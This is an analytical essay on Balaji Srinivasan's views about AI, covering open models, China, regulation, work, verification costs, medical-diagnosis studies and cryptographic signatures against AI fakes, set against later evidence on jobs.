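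A better reply would have been that AI isn't much like a pathogen laboratory, because defenders can use it as well as attackers. But by 2026 Srinivasan thought attackers had the edge, at least for data in a public cloud. In *Personal, Private, Programmable*, a talk at the SuperAI conference on 17 June, Srinivasan (2026) said that the bad guys "only need to win once". He expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, the model that Anthropic had restricted that April because of its hacking ability, and said that AI will probably hack anything in the cloud that it can. If he is right, giving everybody the same model helps whoever attacks first rather than cancelling out the attackers' advantage.

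### Three poles

Srinivasan's case against regulation also depends on competition. In 2023 he forecast a world with three poles, which he labelled NYT, CCP and BTC, after *The New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. They stand for American technology under American rules, Chinese technology under Chinese rules, and "global" technology subject to neither. Some companies fall between two poles, such as Apple, which is American but makes its products in China.

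He expected both of America's rivals, China and the decentralised group, to be strong. He thought China would have the largest and cleanest data sets, with very little privacy, because it could order its whole population to use an app and pay people a few digital yuan to label data. It could also put robots on the streets faster. The decentralised group would ignore copyright and train on every film, book and song. Its money would come from crypto. He thought crypto investors would make up a third to a half of the world's billionaires if Bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars.

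He suggested India as a home for this group. He had talked with a founder of Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, about how India might do for AI what it had done for medicines. He said Indian companies had built a huge generic drug industry by ignoring Western patents, and should be allowed to build "generic AI" by training on copyrighted work, leaving the owners to sue in Indian courts. He pointed out that Hollywood's founders had moved to California partly to get away from Thomas Edison's patents on film-making, and that record companies had shut down Napster but had to negotiate with Spotify, which was safely in Europe.

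The drug industry is a better precedent than Srinivasan made it sound. For decades, India's own law allowed patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so India wasn't just disobeying. It could presumably write an exception for AI too. Spotify is a worse precedent because it pays the record companies.

A company that copies a pill gets a finished product cheaply, but a company that can use every film ever made still has to pay for the computers to train on them. American companies have used copyrighted material too. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026). Anthropic carried on after paying $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated copies.

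### Can small teams compete?

The decentralised group needs small teams to be able to keep up with large companies. The best evidence in Srinivasan's interviews that they can comes from his guest Jeremy Howard. In The Network State Podcast's *Jeremy Howard on Fast.ai* (2025), Howard recalled how fast.ai, which he and his wife funded themselves, beat Google at DAWNBench, a competition to train an image-recognition model as quickly as possible.

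The images were 224 pixels on each side. Howard's team shrank them to 64 for the first 90% of the training and used larger ones only for the last 10%. A 64-pixel image has about one-twelfth as many pixels (224² ÷ 64² = 12.25). If the computation rises in line with the number of pixels, the whole run takes 0.9 ÷ 12.25 + 0.1, or about 17%, of the original amount. Howard chose the size by looking at shrunken pictures. At 32 pixels he could just about see a dog but not tell what kind. He said nobody else had thought of the method, and that Google was then rewarding its staff for using more computing power.

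It's a lovely story, and it does show that a big budget can make people lazy. But DAWNBench gave everybody the same pictures and a fixed target. Companies building the leading language models have no fixed target, so they can spend whatever they save on a larger model. When everybody can copy a trick, whoever has the most computers gains the most from it. Google also learned from the result, and Howard said it published a paper crediting his team.

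### China, and whose model is on the laptop

By 2025 Srinivasan had more or less stopped treating America as one of the poles. Third-party notes on his August appearance on Moonshots describe China as the rising power in the physical world and the internet as the rising power in the digital one, with AI on the internet's side. That month he also discussed regulation and a "battle between the state and the network" with Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, according to the show notes for The a16z Show's *Steven Sinofsky & Balaji Srinivasan on the Future of AI* (2025).

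He argued this at length with Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly state". They recorded the conversation in late 2025, and The Network State Podcast released it in January as *The Engineering State vs The Lawyerly State with Dan Wang* (2026). Srinivasan said American technology companies had finally begun to take China seriously because its AI models were giving them "a run for the money". He also thought China was more likely to build AI that understands the physical world, since its cars, drones and robots collect the necessary data. He had come to see China's internet firewall as farsighted because it would stop foreigners from sending commands to robots in China.

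Wang agreed about the factories but not about America's collapse. He thought both governments were prone to damaging themselves, and that whichever country was ahead would become overconfident and make mistakes. When Srinivasan predicted that technology workers would scatter to small countries around the world, Wang replied that they had already tried something similar when they left San Francisco for Austin, Miami and New York, and that they had then come back. a16z's *Balaji and Dan Wang* (2026), a repost from February, also lists, by title only, a conversation with Steven Glinert about network states, supply chains and strategy for allied coalitions.

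Wang has been right about San Francisco so far. In 2023 Srinivasan warned that it might become the Xerox PARC of AI, after the laboratory that invented much of modern computing and let others profit from it. He said Blue America would "probably succeed in choking the life out of AI" within its own territory. Yet the two best models in Artificial Analysis's ranking ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026) came from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, and Google is an hour's drive away. California now regulates these companies and they haven't left, though Srinivasan could say that the heavy regulation he feared hasn't arrived yet.

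His forecast for open models has been much more accurate. In the June 2026 talk he said they were only a few months behind the best closed ones. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months for the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Srinivasan wants people to use open-weight models to take their data back from large companies. A laptop would hold the model, a private key and files in formats that any program can read. He began with the example of Obsidian, a note-taking app that stores everything as plain text on the user's own computer. People already let Anthropic's Claude search their Obsidian notes. A local model could search them without sending anything to the cloud. People could also share encrypted files through a community's own server or a blockchain.

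This would be good for privacy, but the three-month gap is for the best open model, and the best open models are generally much too big to run on a laptop. He also said that open models improve by learning from the output of closed ones (a method called distillation), and that the companies that make closed models will struggle to earn back what they have spent. If those companies cut back, open models will have less to learn from.

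The decentralised pole also depends heavily on the Chinese one. Srinivasan told Wang that about 80% of new startups were using open Chinese models, "depending on how you count", and credited the figure to Martin Casado. Casado's estimate covered only startups that had already chosen open models, a much smaller group. Still, people who want to be free of both Washington and Beijing are relying on companies that Beijing can order to stop publishing. If Beijing did so, they would have to fall back on other countries' models, and Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

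## What does he say AI will do to work and trust?

Srinivasan said in 2023 that AI would ruin many well-paid American professionals and give everyone else a cheap version of what they sell, and he still thinks so. In 2025 he expected people to write prompts and check the results instead, but by 2026 he was talking mostly about how expensive the checking would be.

### Amplified intelligence

In the December 2023 interview on Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan defended amplified intelligence with an argument from evolution. He cited the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who thinks cooking made us human. Cooking does part of the work of digestion, which left early humans with more energy for growing brains. Srinivasan said clothes had done the same by replacing fur, and tools by replacing fangs, claws and muscle. On this view, people have been half machine since the stone axe, and AI is the next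 step.

In each of his examples, the body lost whatever the tool replaced. Unlike clothes and axes, AI takes over some of people's thinking, so the pattern ought to worry him more than it does.

He claimed that "the smarter you are, the smarter the AI is." Someone with a large vocabulary can ask for finer distinctions, and someone who knows the subject can spot the mistakes. He guessed that AI might triple a person's intelligence, and perhaps do more for clever people. Even if it tripled everyone's intelligence, the gaps would widen, since abilities of 1 and 2 would become 3 and 6.

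He also thought some work would be hard for AI because the rules of that work keep changing. English grammar hardly changes, so five-year-old text is still good training data. Markets change because other traders notice a strategy that works and start trading against it.

### AI, Bitcoin and China

Srinivasan called AI, Bitcoin and China the "ABCs of economic apocalypse for Blue America". AI would take away its income, much of which he thinks comes from licences. Bitcoin would take away its power over money, and China would take away its military power.

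Programmers adopted AI tools at once because they need no licence, whereas doctors and lawyers need one and have strong lobbies to defend licensing. Srinivasan considers doctors and lawyers overpriced compared with what somebody in India could do with an Android phone and generative AI. He expected them to demand protection, as factory workers had when their jobs went to China, and he foresaw "total meltdown" within years or perhaps a decade.

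Labenz liked part of this. His own usual argument for AI is that it could give everyone good medical advice for pennies per visit. But he doubted that the combination would always include a person. He cited chess, where people working with computers were the best players for a while, until computers did better alone.

The period when people and computers played chess as teams is also a problem for Srinivasan's argument. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players but better at running the computers.

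Labenz's other example was the Google DeepMind study of diagnosis, which McDuff and colleagues published in November 2023 as *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*. Twenty doctors worked through 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listing up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The right one was on the list this often:

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
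|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 34% |
| Doctors with search engines and reference works | 44% |
| Doctors with the AI as well | 52% |
| The AI alone | 59% |

Labenz was right that adding a doctor made the AI worse, but he didn't mention that the doctors did much better when they used the AI. The cases were also written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and picked out the facts that mattered.

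Later studies mostly support him. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 doctors. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, GPT-4 helped doctors, but they only matched the model working alone.

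The best evidence for Srinivasan's view comes from people with no medical training. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. This suggests that the user matters a great deal, but the word "amplified" doesn't fit well, because people using the models did much worse than the models alone.

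Labenz also cited work at Nvidia in which GPT-4 beat human experts at writing reward functions, the rules for scoring a robot's progress during training. Srinivasan called all of this "awesome".

### "Middle to middle"

Labenz said in 2023 that AI was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. Srinivasan made a similar point in a June 2025 post, which the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted as *Balaji on AI* (2025). He wrote that AI works "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end", meaning that a person has to say what they want at the start and check the output at the end. He predicted that businesses will spend more of their money on the two ends because AI speeds up the middle.

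Benedict Evans gave Srinivasan an example of AI getting data wrong on The Network State Podcast in July 2025. Evans began his career as a mobile phone analyst, and OpenAI had advertised its Deep Research tool with a report on mobile phones. The report included a table of smartphone adoption by country, which drew on two sources. One was Statista, which had republished another firm's survey. Evans traced the original and found that Deep Research had swapped the percentages. The other source measured web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more.

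Evans said he would expect some of this from an intern, though not the copying error. It bothered him that only a mobile analyst would have noticed the errors. People were praising the tool for researching subjects they knew nothing about, but he thought it was useful only for subjects they knew well. Srinivasan agreed and said this was why he called AI "amplified intelligence."

Srinivasan also drew a distinction, which he had been discussing with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, between work people can check at a glance, such as a picture or a web page, and work they have to read line by line, such as database code or mathematics. Evans wasn't sure this was the right distinction. He had asked for a 1960s French sports car. Anyone can see that two steering wheels are wrong, but only an engineer will know if the car is so badly balanced that it would roll over at the first corner.

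This described mid-2025 well, but it dated quickly. Evans's rule of thumb was that a language model could do whatever you could explain to an intern in 10 or 20 seconds, but probably not a project that needed a half-hour meeting first. In February 2026 the investor Naval Ravikant said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could build an application end to end. He said it drew up a plan, interviewed the user about it and then wrote the program, "instead of just helping you debug things in the middle".

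Srinivasan had allowed for this in his June post, which ended by saying that everything could change if AI began to prompt and verify itself and to copy itself in the physical world. He called these open research questions. Within a year, the questions about prompting and verification had partial answers for software.

### Is everyone a CEO?

If AI does the middle of every task, people still have to decide what to do, explain it clearly and judge the result. That is roughly a chief executive's job, and third-party notes on Srinivasan's August 2025 appearance on Moonshots quote him as saying "AI means everybody's a CEO". He thought this would reverse the extreme specialisation of the 20th century.

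Generalists gain because AI makes them passable at many trades. In his 2025 essay, Srinivasan wrote that AI lets a person do any job, such as designing an app or animating special effects, though a specialist may still have to polish the result. He discussed the same subject on a podcast with Casado and Torenberg that July. a16z's notes for the episode list a chapter on specialists and generalists but don't include what any of them said in it.

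He also wrote that AI takes the job of the previous AI, as when Midjourney replaced Stable Diffusion for making images. This is true of businesses that already use AI for images, but their first image generator may well have replaced an illustrator.

Srinivasan's idea of "everyone a CEO" leaves open whether there will be enough demand for their work. If one person with AI can do the work of ten copywriters, customers have to want ten times as much copy, or some of the ten will have nothing to do. Srinivasan's former firm, a16z, thinks customers will want more. Fortune (2026) reported in May on the firm's case against an AI "job apocalypse", which relies partly on the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. The article also quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who says Excel made financial analysis so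 cheap that far more businesses bought it, and accountants kept their jobs.

Evans had an example that points the other way. He once charted the number of lift attendants in the United States, and it made a perfect bell curve. Early lifts needed a driver to work the lever that controlled acceleration and braking. After buttons replaced the lever, attendants pressed them for passengers for a while, and then passengers pressed them themselves. America still has plenty of lifts but almost no attendants, and a job writing prompts looks uncomfortably like the job of the attendant who only pressed the button.

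Evans doubted that anyone could predict these effects from the technology alone. Uber wrecked the taxi business, but Airbnb mostly added to the hotel business, because a traveller who arrives late the night before a client meeting wants a reliable hotel. The iPhone destroyed the old phone makers but barely affected the mobile networks, whose business was owning masts and spectrum. So it matters which part of a profession AI replaces. A doctor sells knowledge, which AI can now supply, but also examines patients, operates on them and is legally liable for mistakes.

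### The backlash

Srinivasan expected people to fight back. In 2023 he told Labenz that the divide between left and right would give way to a new one between "Uncle Ted" and "Uncle Fred". Uncle Ted is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to go back to nature. Uncle Fred is Friedrich Nietzsche, and stands for people who want to improve themselves and reach the stars. Srinivasan expected each side to draw people from both left and right.

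By the time he spoke to Evans, he had an economic explanation. Evans remarked that the Luddites were largely high-status, self-employed craftsmen whom machines were pushing into low-status work. Srinivasan replied with the "elephant graph", which plots income growth for each income group worldwide from about 1991 to 2008. Most of the world and the very rich gained a lot, but people around the 80th to 90th percentile, including much of the Western middle class, gained almost nothing. Srinivasan acknowledged that some economists dispute the graph.

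He thought AI would do the same to Blue America, and robots to Red America. Somebody supervising medical results for $200,000 a year in the United States might end up earning $20,000, and so might somebody in Vietnam who now earns $2,000. Patients would get cheaper care, but the American would be furious. He saw the burning of Waymo's driverless taxis as an early sign of that anger.

The backlash did arrive. WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned against aspects of AI in the midterm elections. Their complaints were job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Only job losses fit his explanation, since a parent who worries about a chatbot, for example, hasn't lost any status to it.

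### When checking costs more than writing

Srinivasan spoke mainly about verification with Torenberg on *The a16z Show* on 7 April 2026. According to a16z's show notes, he argued that AI makes things cheaper to create but more expensive to verify. Tamati (2026) quotes parts of the episode in a blog post, *AI Doesn't Take Your Job*.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst takes six hours to write a market report containing 40 figures. With AI, she spends ten minutes on the prompt and gets a draft at once. But some of the figures may be wrong, as in Evans's smartphone table, and tracing each one to its source takes nine minutes. Checking all 40 takes six hours, so the report takes ten minutes longer with AI than without it.

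A colleague who knows the market can judge 30 of the figures in the same draft on sight, at a minute each, and has to trace only the other ten. He spends 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 minutes and saves nearly four hours. This is what Srinivasan means when he says that shortcuts work only for experts. Tamati quotes him as saying that people who don't know "how to go the long way around" cannot debug the AI.

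Tamati concludes that AI helps specialists and hurts generalists, which is nearly the opposite of what Srinivasan wrote in 2025. Both can be true of different work, because generalists do well where anyone can spot a mistake and specialists do well where spotting one takes expertise. But experts learn by doing the work themselves, usually in junior jobs. If firms give that work to AI, it's hard to see who will be able to check it in 20 years.

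He also concludes that physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones because digital tasks are less clearly defined, whereas it is easy to check whether a robot moved a box. This is surprising, since a machine-written summary of the July 2025 episode lists movement among the problems that turned out to be harder than language. Easy checking helps, but a robot also needs good hands, and it can't undo a dropped box. So far AI has advanced much further in programming than in housework.

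Srinivasan also concludes that work will move inside "trusted tribes". Because strangers can now send unlimited plausible rubbish, he expects people to deal with those they already know and the internet to become "a lot more like the Chinese internet". This is believable, given the applications employers now receive when they advertise a job. But knowing a colleague only tells you that she isn't trying to cheat you. If she pastes in an AI draft without reading it, the figures can be as wrong as a stranger's.

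His argument about trust also undermines his forecast about licensed professions. In 2023 he said the threat to American doctors was somebody in India with a phone, but that person is outside the American patient's trusted tribe. Medical licences exist to show that somebody has checked a doctor whom the patient doesn't know. If checking gets harder, a licence should be worth more.

### Where checking became cheap

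Srinivasan told Evans in 2025 that if AI produced mathematics in a field you didn't know, you would have to be Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to tell whether it was gibberish. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with code that a computer can check.

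Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Someone still has to check that the theorem stated is the one they wanted, but that is usually a small fraction of the reading, and verifying the rest doesn't require the expertise of a mathematician like Terence Tao.

Software has changed in the same way. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Such a translation is unusually easy to check, because the new program should do what the old one did. The project also fits the idea of amplified intelligence fairly well, since the engineer was an expert.

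Checking gets easier wherever someone can write down exactly what a correct answer is, which is bad news for people who hope to earn a living by checking. On another a16z episode, the economist Christian Catalini said his own work started from the idea that "anything that can be measured will be automated". By that reasoning, the CEOs in Srinivasan's forecast keep their jobs only as long as their judgement is hard to measure.

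### Signatures against fakes

Srinivasan's remedy for fakes is cryptography. He told Labenz in 2023 that "AI makes everything fake" and that crypto makes things hard to fake again. A photographer's software would reduce a picture to a short digital fingerprint and sign the fingerprint with her private key. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, and the check would fail if even one pixel had been changed. Recording the fingerprint on a blockchain would add a date that is extremely expensive to falsify.

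He said this shows that whoever holds the key "asserted that this object existed at this time". It doesn't show that the picture is real, because she could sign an AI-generated image, or a thief could sign one with her key. The date shows only that the file is at least that old, and someone also has to establish that the key is hers.

In his 2025 posts, Srinivasan wrote that AI cannot fake a balance on a blockchain. That's true because the blockchain record determines the balance, but this favourable example made blockchains sound like a stronger remedy for AI fakes than they are. If a blockchain records that a bridge has collapsed, somebody still has to check the bridge to find out whether the record is true.

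Zero-knowledge proofs, which he also recommended to Labenz, let someone prove that a calculation is right without revealing the data behind it. A laboratory could publish how many people in a study carry a G or a C at one point in their DNA, and prove the count, without disclosing anybody's genome. The proof can't show that the laboratory sequenced real people. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a company ran the AI model it said it ran. He admitted that they needed a lot of extra computing.

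He has since applied the idea to journalism, though only show notes are available for these conversations. *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025) covers cryptographic verification as part of a new "truth infrastructure". On 22 April 2026 he returned to the subject with Torenberg and Jaffee. According to a16z's notes, they discussed how AI-made content was breaking hiring, online communication and journalism. On 1 May he debated the subject with Taylor Lorenz, a journalist he had quarrelled with in public. The notes for *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media* (Jaffee, Srinivasan and Lorenz, 2026) describe competing visions that range from "webs of trust", in which people vouch for the keys of people they know, to journalism, privacy and public accountability.

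Signatures would help with some of this. An employer could confirm that a university issued a degree, and a newspaper could show that a video came from its own reporter. Signatures would help much less with investigative reporting, where the important document is often one its author would never sign. A whistleblower who signed it with a known key would reveal their identity.

### The jobs so far

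The American labour market doesn't appear to be collapsing yet. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 ("November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs", HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 ("Goldman crunches the layoff math", Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month.

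The count is a rough guide, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and layoff figures leave out the people it never hired. Goldman sees AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

Almost none of the jobs Goldman lists as under pressure needs a licence. The list includes graphic designers, which fits Srinivasan's 2023 forecast that AI threatened artists, journalists and screenwriters, among others. It does not include the doctors and lawyers whose ruin he predicted. Parts of the technology industry are on the list, although he had said that AI amplified programmers. So are designers and marketers, whom he later expected AI to turn into CEOs.
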